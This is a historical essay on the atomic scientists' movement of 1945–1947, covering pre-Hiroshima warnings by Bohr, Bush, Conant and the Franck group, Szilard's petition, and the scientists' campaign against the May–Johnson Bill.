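# The atomic scientists' movement of 1945–1947 and the push for international control of atomic energy

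## The bomb, the people who built it and the problem of control

The atomic scientists' movement was a campaign run from August 1945 to 1947 by physicists, chemists and engineers of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. They wanted the public to understand the new weapon and governments to agree on international control of atomic energy. International control then meant binding international rules, or an international body, to govern atomic weapons and the materials and plants that make them. In the autumn of 1945 the scientists helped defeat the May–Johnson Bill, a War Department bill that most of the rank and file saw as military control of their field. The following spring they supplied most of the ideas in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American proposal for an international atomic energy authority. The United States took a revised version,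 the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, where it failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about newer technologies such as artificial intelligence. They describe it as a rare moment when influential people in the only state with a new weapon seriously considered giving up its monopoly. Some physics is needed to understand why those people considered it and why it was so hard to arrange.

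### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

Coal gives off heat when it burns because burning rearranges the outer electrons of its atoms. Burning does not change the nucleus, the small, heavy core of protons and neutrons at the center of each atom, which holds far more energy. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account he wrote for the government, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth (1945) stated that a kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy would yield 25 billion kilowatt-hours, compared with 8.5 from burning a kilogram of coal. Smyth also noted that splitting uranium converts only about a tenth of one percent of its mass. Even so, a kilogram of uranium would release roughly three million times as much energy as the coal if every atom in it split.

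Neutrons set off fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus. A neutron has no electric charge, so the charges inside an atom do not deflect it, and it travels until it hits a nucleus. Certain very heavy nuclei then break in two, releasing energy and more neutrons. When these neutrons split other nuclei, physicists call the process a chain reaction. If on average one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a reactor. If more than one does, the reaction grows, and in a bomb the growth is over in about a millionth of a second.

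Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Only one part in 140 is uranium-235, which splits readily, according to Time's *Atomic Age Manhattan District*. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting, so the reaction dies out.

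One route to a bomb is therefore to separate out the uranium-235. Chemistry is no help, because isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, and engineers had to exploit a difference in weight of about one percent. One method pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, over and over, since the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Another sent uranium through the field of huge magnets, which bend the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. The plants for this were, in the judgment of Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, "huge and bulky in the extreme," and they consumed enormous amounts of power. (This is the document that everyone soon called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.)

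The other route makes a new element, plutonium. General Leslie Groves's top-secret April memorandum, *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945), described the machine that makes it, a large cube of stacked graphite that the project called a pile. Tubes running through the graphite hold cylinders of uranium in aluminum jackets. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235 before uranium-238 can absorb them. Enough of them do so to keep the chain reaction going. Uranium-238 captures some of the others and turns, in steps, into plutonium, which also sustains a chain reaction. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, workers can separate them chemically, without sorting atoms by weight.

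Both routes produced a working bomb, using uranium-235 for Hiroshima and plutonium for Nagasaki. At the time, the two materials were commonly called fissionable material, and making enough of it was by far the largest part of the work.

### The same plants for power and for bombs

A reactor that makes plutonium also makes heat, which can drive a turbine, so an operator who wants only electricity gets plutonium too. Uranium-235 from a separation plant can likewise fuel a reactor or a bomb. Power and weapons both require ore, refining, reactors, separation plants and people who know how to run them, and the work diverges only late, when somebody starts designing and assembling a weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the two lines of development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent." Later writers call this property dual use.

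The overlap between peaceful and military uses of fissionable material undermines the most obvious remedy, a treaty in which every country promises not to build bombs. Barnard and colleagues considered a treaty that bars the use of plutonium in weapons but lets each country run nuclear piles for heat and power. Each country could then legally accumulate fissionable material, and only its promise would keep it from using that material in bombs. Diversion, the secret transfer of material or plant from peaceful use to weapons, might begin without any visible change at a plant. Neighbors would know this and worry even if nobody was cheating, which would give them a reason to start secret work of their own.

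Some people whom Barnard and colleagues regarded as responsible had proposed giving up atomic energy altogether and making further research illegal. Barnard and colleagues rejected such a ban, partly because they thought the benefits of atomic energy were within reach and partly because they believed that no police force could suppress the wish to find things out. Zaidi and Dafoe find the same reasoning among supporters of international control generally, who thought a simple ban would throw the benefits away. In 1945 those benefits were mostly a forecast, and no pile had yet run a power station. Smyth saw no early prospect of nuclear-powered cars and thought that power for special purposes might come within ten years. He expected more, over the same period, from radioactive materials in research and perhaps in medicine. A wartime panel of four leading physicists, whose unpublished findings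 Barnard and colleagues quoted, was more optimistic about power and expected working demonstration units within a few years, but it too thought that the gains to research would probably outweigh those from a new source of power. On this evidence, a ban would have sacrificed little in the short run.

Control looked possible only because every path to a bomb begins with uranium. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only in a reaction that uranium has started. Both metals occur in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, so a control body would have a limited number of places to watch. But Barnard and colleagues expected this scarcity to make countries compete for the rich deposits even more bitterly than they competed for oil.

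### The Manhattan Project and its secrecy

The US Army took over the bomb program in 1942 and put Groves, an engineer officer, in charge that September. The program cost about $2 billion. Four of its sites matter most to this history.

- **Chicago.** The Metallurgical Laboratory, under the physicist Arthur Compton, worked out how to make plutonium. The first pile ran there in December 1942.
- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee.** The plants that separated uranium-235 stood here, along with a smaller pile.
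- **Hanford, Washington.** Three large piles produced plutonium in quantity.
- **Los Alamos, New Mexico.** A laboratory under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer designed and built the bombs.

Very few people knew how these places fitted together. Groves considered compartmentalization, as the Army called it, central to security. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* records his rule that people should learn whatever their own work required "and nothing else." Managers broke up plant blueprints so that no single reader could see the whole design. Commercial firms were not allowed to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave the workers a plausible but false account of what they were making. An agreement of June 1943 between Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer named the people at Chicago and Los Alamos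 who might exchange information, and barred them from discussing production piles, weapons and timetables.

Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer insisted that his scientists talk to one another, and the laboratory held a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

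Many scientists hated compartmentalization. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month, largely because of it. Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago, told a committee of Congress after the war that it had delayed the project by eighteen months, because two facts that together showed how to get enough uranium-235 were in different compartments. On another occasion he said that compartments did not work very well, since important matters leaked through them. The two complaints are in tension, and nobody can test the first. Groves, by contrast, believed that the rule had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work. James Franck, another Chicago physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but he still thought the system had wasted talent and time.

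The secrecy extended to elected politicians and the press. In 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, the Secretary of War and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives and four senators. National Counterintelligence Center historians found that those leaders kept the project secret from the vast majority of Congress for the rest of the year while the funding passed. In June 1943, a federal office had asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of elements that included uranium, and they mostly complied.

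The project's security had a mixed record against foreign governments. Its security officers found no German or Japanese spying, but two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, then an ally. Neither knew about the other. By the summer of 1945, Soviet intelligence therefore knew far more about the bomb than most members of Congress did.

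When news of the bomb broke, the people who had worked on the project were almost the only Americans who had had time to think about it. In the official account, which the government released on August 12, 1945, six days after Hiroshima, Smyth wrote that the bomb raised "political and social questions" and that military security had given Congress and the people no chance to debate them. His preface addressed the country's scientists and engineers as the group who could understand such weapons and explain them to their fellow citizens. It was an odd thing to find in a War Department publication, and it closely described what many of the scientists were about to do.

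### August 1945

American aircraft dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and the second on Nagasaki on August 9. The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people. Japan announced its surrender on August 15. The United States was now the only country with atomic weapons, which historians call the American monopoly. Americans disagreed sharply about how long it would last.

The Soviet Union, the other great military power, had fought Germany alongside the United States and Britain. The allies had never been close, however, and Zaidi and Dafoe date a growing mistrust from early 1945. The Americans and the British had worked on the bomb together without including the Soviets. The Soviet government already had its own bomb project by August 1945, when people were hoping to prevent an arms race, and it sped up that project after Hiroshima.

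The United Nations, which might have dealt with this, was two months old. Fifty countries had signed its Charter in San Francisco in June 1945, three weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Charter made no provision for atomic weapons. It set up two main political bodies. In the General Assembly, every member has a vote and majorities decide. The Security Council is smaller and can act against a threat to peace, but each of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto a decision, which means blocking it by voting against it.

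The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that most members of the Assembly stood closer to Washington than to Moscow, so an atomic energy control body that answered to the Assembly would have left the Soviet Union in a permanent minority. A body that answered to the Council would have let the Soviet Union veto anything it disliked. It would also have let any permanent member that broke the rules veto its own punishment, and the permanent members included the countries most likely to build bombs.

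The scientists therefore faced two questions. The first was whether countries could have the benefits of atomic energy without racing one another to build bombs, since the same plants could serve both purposes. The second was what scientists could do about it, since they knew the technical facts better than anyone but held none of the government posts with the power to decide.

The main events ran as follows.

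| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1944 | The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, in a memorandum for President Roosevelt, urges international control |
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who direct American war science, warn the Secretary of War of an arms race |
| April 1945 | Roosevelt dies; Harry Truman becomes president |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| June 1945 | Governments sign the United Nations Charter |
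| July 16, 1945 | First test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | Bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| October 1945 | The May–Johnson Bill enters Congress |
| November 15, 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada declare for international control |
| December 1945 | The Soviet Union agrees in Moscow to a UN commission; the rival McMahon Bill enters Congress |
| January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) |
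| March 1946 | The State Department publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report |
| June 14, 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC |
| June 19, 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet counterproposal |
| August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act, which creates a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in the United States |
| December 31, 1946 | Ten members of the UNAEC vote for the American plan; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
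| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

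## The warnings scientists gave before Hiroshima

Some of the people building the bomb began warning governments about an arms race in the first half of 1944, more than a year before Hiroshima. Security rules required them to do this in secret. They wrote to or visited a handful of officials but did not get what they asked for.

### Niels Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, the most admired atomic physicist in Europe, escaped from German-occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. He joined the British scientists on the Manhattan Project and was soon thinking mainly about what would happen after the war. Oppenheimer, who knew him at Los Alamos, later described his reasoning in The New York Review of Books. Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was certain that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not last into peacetime. He therefore expected an arms race, which would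 become easier to enter because a country starting in 1953 or 1963 would not find the work nearly as hard as the Americans had in 1943. He thought countries could control atomic energy while leaving science and peaceful uses free only if they became much more open with one another.

Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to consult the Soviet Union early, while the three were still allies and before the bomb was built. He made this case in a memorandum of July 3, 1944, which he quoted after the war in an open letter to the United Nations that the Nuclear Museum reproduces. Without an agreement, he wrote, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by a "perpetual menace to human society." He also thought that since every country would need protection from the new weapon, talks about that shared need might build enough confidence to settle other quarrels. He believed an early approach did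 not have to interfere with using the bomb in the war.

Bohr had unusually good connections. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and a friend of Roosevelt, carried Bohr's concerns to the White House, and British officials arranged for Bohr to see Churchill on May 16, 1944. Churchill angrily rejected the idea, according to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*. By other accounts, he regarded the weapon as merely a bigger bomb that did not change the principles of war. Bohr followed up on May 22 with the *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), which was mostly a courteous report on the project's progress and ended with a warning about future competition between nations.

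Roosevelt was friendlier when he saw Bohr on August 26. He listened sympathetically and said he would find out what Churchill thought. Bohr pressed the case again on September 7 in *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA (1944)*. Less than two weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and initialed a short secret agreement. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the bomb project, they recorded that the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb, with a view to international control, "is not accepted." They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Churchill had learned that Bohr was in touch with a Soviet physicist, and he wrote to his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes."

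That suspicion was misplaced. The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited Bohr to Moscow, and Bohr had shown the letter to British security officers. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that Bohr knew the Soviets had been aware of the American project since 1942. If so, officially telling them about the project would have revealed very little. Stalin might still not have responded as Bohr hoped, and Bohr's only evidence about him was what he knew of Soviet scientists.

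### Bush and Conant

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was his deputy on atomic matters. Unlike Bohr, they belonged to the small group that managed the bomb project from Washington, but they had independently reached a view of the arms race similar to his. On September 19, 1944, they told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the government would have to release some information about the bomb.

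Neither man knew about the Hyde Park agreement. Roosevelt showed it to none of his advisers, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history on an Energy Department website. A note to the agreement's official text says that after his death, officials could not find an authenticated copy and Stimson had to ask the British for one. Bush got a hint of the agreement on September 22, when Roosevelt called him to the White House without naming a subject. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Cherwell was in the room, that Roosevelt described Frankfurter's worries about postwar policy, and that he had apparently told Frankfurter he did not know what Frankfurter meant.

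In the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) of September 23, Bush reported that he and Groves saw little danger of Bohr giving away the more secret parts of the work. Two days later, in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he had told Stimson he was disturbed because the president seemed to have negotiated postwar atomic relations with Churchill with Cherwell as the only technical adviser present. It also seemed to Bush that the president had thought the matter "only part way through."

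On September 30, Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum. They expected bombs by the following August, each as powerful as 1,000 to 10,000 tons of ordinary explosive, and warned that a hydrogen bomb perhaps a thousand times stronger might follow. They thought any country with good scientists and industry could catch up with the United States and Britain in three or four years. They therefore proposed that the government publish everything except manufacturing and military details as soon as it had demonstrated the first bomb. It could hold the demonstration over enemy territory or in America, and then warn Japan to surrender. They also proposed that after the war an international office oversee a free exchange of scientific information, with staff who had access to laboratories and military establishments in every country. Bush and Conant expected the Soviets and many Americans to resist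 this, but they thought secret competition was more dangerous.

Stimson took the memorandum seriously but acted on it slowly. In March 1945, he told Roosevelt that before using the first bomb, the government had to choose between keeping the weapon a closely held secret and seeking international control. Roosevelt died on April 12 without choosing. Until they returned to the subject that autumn, Bush and Conant's main gain was a place on the committee that advised the next president.

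### Discontent in Chicago

The other warnings came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. By 1944, its scientists had solved most of their main problems, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble a weapon. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) attributes the dissent to this difference, which gave the Chicago scientists more time and distance for second thoughts. Younger staff organized seminars on the future of atomic energy even though, as Byers notes, the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

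The scientists' first formal report was mostly about research. Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, wrote to Arthur Compton in July 1944 to propose a study of the field's prospects, and chaired a committee that included James Franck and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. The committee called its subject "nucleonics," by analogy with electronics, and sent Compton its *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, or Jeffries Report, on November 18. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, studied the archive's complete copy and found a long discussion of how universities, companies and government should divide the work in peacetime. Some scientists feared that the project's industrial contractors wanted a monopoly. Lothar Nordheim, a theoretical physicist, wrote to the committee that after the war "the only group with real information and no direct bias will be scientists." Many of his colleagues shared this belief,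 which was convenient for scientists.

The section that historians of the scientists' movement usually cite concerned international relations. The committee warned that an aggressor could smuggle in atomic weapons and destroy cities without notice, and that any peace would be only an armistice if countries developed these weapons without control. It called for an international administration with police powers over the means of atomic warfare. But the committee was writing for the director of a laboratory, who had no authority over foreign policy.

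In March 1945, Leo Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein supplied a letter of introduction. Szilard argued that the bomb would matter more after the war than during it and might leave the United States less safe, because an enemy could bring bombs ashore along its long coastline, drive them into its cities by truck and explode them later. Einstein's letter was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when the president died. Truman's staff sent Szilard instead to James Byrnes, a South Carolina politician who would soon be Secretary of State.

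Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky of the Chicago laboratory met Byrnes on May 28. Szilard wanted to discuss an international agreement, but Byrnes, as Szilard recalled, was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable." Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Szilard's recollection is the main evidence for this conversation, but Byrnes's later conduct is consistent with it.

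### The Franck Report

Stimson had just set up the Interim Committee to advise the president on atomic energy, both military and civilian. He gave it a provisional name because he had formed it without Congress's knowledge. He chaired it, and its members included Byrnes, Bush, Conant, Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and officials from the State and Navy Departments. The committee took advice from a Scientific Panel made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. On June 1, 1945, at Byrnes's suggestion, the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers reports that historians believe Truman made the decision that day, after seeing Byrnes.

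Arthur Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee on June 2 and invited their views. The Nuclear Museum says he reported the committee's findings, but Byers thinks he did not mention its advice to use the bomb. The document that followed supports Byers, since the Chicago scientists wrote as though the use of the bomb were still undecided.

Franck led a group of seven: himself, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. The original report in the National Archives lists only these seven names. A Federation of American Scientists page gives the number of signatures as seventy, which is the usual count for the petition that Szilard circulated a month later. Rabinowitch, a chemist, drafted the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

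*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued for an international agreement by ruling out other ways the United States might protect itself. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, because British scientists already knew most of the science, the French could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. The United States also could not corner the supply of uranium. Its friends controlled the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and would very probably find its own.

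A third possibility was to stay ahead by making more and better bombs. The Chicago group thought this would not prevent a surprise attack and might provoke one, because a rival that feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first. It could hide bombs in American cities and explode them all at once. The group estimated that an enemy with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, enough to cripple a country whose people and factories were concentrated in a few large cities. The only protection they saw, apart from an agreement, was to scatter those people and factories across the countryside. They knew how drastic this was and mentioned it partly to show what the country would face without an agreement.

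The Franck Report of June 1945 warned that a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" that the weapon existed. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima.

Franck and colleagues believed that every nation had reason to fear the bomb, so only mistrust could prevent the agreement on which safety depended. They thought a sudden attack on a Japanese city would be the worst possible start, because other governments would find it hard to believe that a country which had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning really wanted to abolish it. So they recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

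The Chicago scientists accepted that, after the demonstration, the bomb might be used against Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps following an ultimatum. *False Dissenters* (*American Diplomacy*, 2001) blames Compton for the later, mistaken belief that they opposed any atomic attack.

The Franck Report also considered what to do if international control was unlikely. In that case, it argued, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start an arms race. The United States was about to learn how to turn common uranium and thorium into bomb material, and should keep the bomb secret while it built up its lead. Other countries would then have to rely on guesswork, without knowing that a bomb was possible. The report made an exception if Congress would not pay for further research without a demonstration. It found reason not to use the bomb on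 Japan immediately, whether or not international control was likely.

The pessimistic version of the argument was weaker than the group could have known, because Fuchs and Hall were already sending Moscow details of the bomb's design. The optimistic version depended on the claim that the Soviet Union would want an agreement if it trusted the other side, for which the group gave little support. The group predicted the arms race more accurately than the diplomacy.

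The group tentatively described two ways control could work. An international board could ration uranium ore, with agents posted at the mines, so that no country had enough for large-scale production. This would be simple, but it would rule out atomic power. Alternatively, countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors kept account of every pound of uranium. To stop a country from building up a stock that it could quickly turn into bombs, the group passed on a suggestion for denaturing, or diluting the fissionable material with other isotopes so that it would be useless in weapons but still work in engines. They thought a process to undo this would take two or three years to develop. Any obstruction of the inspectors would count as withdrawal from the agreement.

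### The Scientific Panel's answer

Franck took the report to Washington, but Stimson was not available, and according to the Nuclear Museum it is unclear whether he ever read it. In a covering note dated June 12, Compton wrote that the Chicago group had not mentioned the lives that using the bomb might save, or the danger that without military use the world would not grasp what another war would mean. He was wrong about the lives, since Franck and his colleagues had written of "the saving of American lives" and argued that the loss of trust might outweigh it. They did disagree with him about the need for military use, though they had proposed the demonstration partly to make the same impression without an attack. Byers concludes that Compton meant to weaken the report's effect.

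The four members of the Scientific Panel replied on June 16. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), they recommended that before using the bomb the United States tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about its progress and invite suggestions for cooperation. They reported that their colleagues disagreed about a demonstration, but they could think of none likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

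Practical objections to a demonstration had already come up over lunch at the Interim Committee's meeting on May 31. The bomb might fail in front of its audience, the Japanese might shoot down the plane, or they might move American prisoners into the target area. The committee's scientific panel also thought that its obligation to save American lives favored using the bomb. It leaned toward colleagues who believed that military use would improve the prospects for peace, because only a real attack would frighten governments into giving up war. Franck's group expected such an attack to destroy trust, and no evidence available in June 1945 could settle the disagreement.

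The panel's position probably also mattered. Byers points to Oppenheimer's close work with Groves and with the committee choosing targets, and to Compton's belief that the United States should keep atomic weapons away from totalitarian governments. Oppenheimer later admitted that he and the others knew almost nothing about the military situation in Japan and had assumed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so. The panel itself said it had no special competence in political and military questions. The Interim Committee had asked the four scientists whether there was an alternative to a plan it had already approved, without giving them the information they needed to look for one.

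On June 21, the committee reaffirmed its advice and accepted a version of the panel's proposal to inform the Soviet Union. Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative, changed his mind about the advice and wrote on June 27 that Japan should have a few days' warning. He was the only member of the committee to dissent in writing. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, without mentioning atomic energy or control.

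### Szilard's petition

Szilard stopped trying to persuade officials one at a time and began collecting signatures. He did not expect to prevent the bombing, but he wanted many scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. Fifty-nine people signed his first version, which asked Truman to rule out using the bomb in the present war. To win more support, he softened the request. The final petition, dated July 17, 1945, asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. Szilard warned that a country that set the precedent of using atomic bombs might open an era of devastation. Seventy people in Chicago signed this version.

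It was still a minority view there, or at least a disputed one. On July 12, at Compton's request, the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15 percent chose whatever military use would bring surrender with the fewest American military casualties. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" and then another chance to surrender. Another 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and the rest wanted no military use in the war. But nobody had defined a military demonstration in Japan. Some of those who chose it may have imagined an attack on an isolated base, while officials in Washington could read it as support for bombing a city. Compton reported it as the favored option and his own preference. American Diplomacy calls the summaries he sent with the petitions highly opinionated.

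Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as the rules required. Compton passed it to the Army on July 24, but Groves's office did not deliver it to Stimson's until August 1. By then the order to bomb Japan had already gone out, on July 25, and Truman was still abroad. He almost certainly never saw the petition. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had refused to let it circulate, arguing that scientists should not use their position to influence political decisions.

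A year earlier, Einstein had suggested to Bohr that the two of them approach leading scientists in the main countries directly. Bohr declined because it would have broken wartime security. The Chicago scientists also kept to the rules, and found that this gave control of their message to the people they were trying to persuade. Compton and Groves decided what went forward, when, and with what comment, and nobody had to reply. Rabinowitch later compared the experience to living behind a "soundproof wall" because a scientist could write to Washington, or go there and talk to somebody, and never hear back.

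Secrecy also kept the public from learning that anyone had objected. When Szilard asked to publish his petition in August 1945, after the bombings, the Army refused and classified it. Rabinowitch got the Franck Report declassified only in early 1946, and with cuts. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, traced eight changes, several of which had no technical purpose. The censors removed the statement that a surprise attack could destroy the chances of an agreement. They also blacked out a sentence, which Wellerstein later deciphered from the original, expressing the group's fear that other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany" (he is unsure only of "nascent"). By then the scientists had found a larger audience through the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, which they set up after the war to make their case in public. About 90 percent of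 the laboratory's scientists joined.

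## How the scientists organized and fought the May–Johnson Bill

Most people at Los Alamos thought little about the politics of the bomb until the war was over. Willy Higinbotham, who led an electronics group there, went a few times to Oppenheimer's living room to hear Bohr talk about the future, but found him almost impossible to understand. Higinbotham's daughter published his recollections in *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* (Schletter, 2015). He recalled that colleagues began meeting in his office in the evenings as soon as Japan surrendered. They were discouraged that Groves estimated the Soviets would need fifteen years to build a bomb, and that members of Congress were talking about defenses against it.

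About sixty people met on August 20, 1945, and agreed to form an organization. They discussed whether it should also look after scientists' welfare, but soon settled on international control as its only business. On August 30, about five hundred people voted overwhelmingly to create the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. They claimed in their motion that scientists had "special social responsibilities" because of what they knew. Higinbotham was surprised to become chairman. He thought people trusted him because he lacked Szilard's strong beliefs and looked for positions everyone could agree on.

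*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) gives the association's message as a slogan: "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" There was no secret because scientists anywhere could work out how to make a bomb once they knew it was possible. There was no defense because some bombers always get through. Higinbotham recalled that the best air defenses in Europe had shot down ten percent of the attackers, which would not save a city from atomic bombs.

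Edward Teller, a physicist who later championed the hydrogen bomb, refused to endorse world control because it was a political rather than a technical conclusion. Szilard answered, as Higinbotham heard it, that anyone who warns a theater audience of a fire should also point out the exits. But Teller had a point. Physicists could say with authority that other countries would get the bomb, and perhaps that inspectors could police an agreement, but they had no special knowledge of whether governments would sign one.

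### The Federation of Atomic Scientists

Similar associations formed at Chicago and Oak Ridge, and they stayed quiet in public for about two months. Szilard explained that the War Department had asked for "the greatest possible reserve" (quoted in Drueding 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). The associations began speaking publicly in October, when the department's bill reached Congress, and the fight over it turned them into a national organization.

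Accounts differ on when that organization began. Drueding writes that people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington by October 31 to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* says November. Delegates probably agreed to combine at the end of October and announced it a few days later, since *Atomic Power*, a newspaper report from New York, carried the news on November 8. In January 1946, the project's site groups expanded into the Federation of American Scientists, with Higinbotham as its first chairman, so some accounts treat 1946 as the founding year.

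The membership figures also refer to different dates. The November report said that more than 90 percent of 1,300 scientific workers on the bomb had formed the federation, which would be about 1,200 people. The federation claims nearly 2,500 members by 1948, and the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Protest Movements* gives some 3,000 at its height. Such growth is plausible because the federation had begun to seek support beyond the Manhattan Project.

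Most of the active members were young. Drueding counts only six people aged thirty-five or older among the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945. Szilard, Condon and the Nobel laureate Harold Urey gave the movement some seniority, but Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence, Conant and Arthur Compton stayed out of it. They already advised the government, and most of them had at first supported the bill the federation was fighting.

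### What the bill would have done

The May–Johnson Bill began with the Interim Committee, which had asked for a law to govern atomic energy after the war. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, wrote the bill and modeled its organization on the Manhattan Project. On October 3, 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass legislation, and Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill.

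The May–Johnson Bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy in charge of day-to-day operations. Military officers could hold these two posts, though the bill did not require it. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago when copies arrived, wrote to Higinbotham that people there took the wording to mean an Army man as administrator and a Navy man as his deputy. They expected the commissioners, who would have their main jobs elsewhere, to leave much of the work to these two. Drueding thinks the bill was not an overt grab for military control, and its text supports her, but the scientists feared the military control it allowed.

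The commission would have had custody of all ores, plants, stocks, patents and technical information. It would also have controlled any research involving fission or transmutation (turning one element into another) on any scale, so a small university experiment could have needed its approval. The bill told the commission to encourage research in universities and hospitals, but the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations complained that it provided no way to enforce such instructions (quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*).

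Under the bill, breaking a security rule could have brought up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Garisto puts the fine at $10,000, but the Atomic Archive and Drueding, who draws on Alice Kimball Smith's detailed history of the movement, give the larger figure. For passing on information with intent to endanger American interests, the maximum was thirty years and $300,000. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists also saw that the commission could use its security rules to hide its actions, which would make it "virtually immune from outside criticism or review."

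Drueding finds that the scientists objected most to the bill's making no allowance for a future agreement on international control and saying very little about peaceful uses. Howard Curtis of the Oak Ridge association thought a foreign scientist would conclude from the bill that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way." Because the State Department was still trying to work out an international agreement, it had raised a related objection to the draft.

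### Why senior scientists supported it

Bush and Conant had sent the War Department an outline for such a law in 1944, and the bill drew on it. They had also urged an international exchange of information that year, so they almost certainly did not think that a strong domestic commission ruled out an international agreement. Bush told May's committee that this was a "nationalistic world" in which every country would want the bomb. He thought this required a strong United States and a suitable domestic law for the time being.

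Oppenheimer's reasons were more practical. He wanted Congress to act quickly so that physicists could get back to work and diplomats would have something to build on. On October 11, he, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release that called the bill the fruit of "well-informed and experienced consideration." The following week, he admitted to a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill. He did know that "you could do almost anything under that bill," and that a wise commission could therefore work with almost complete freedom.

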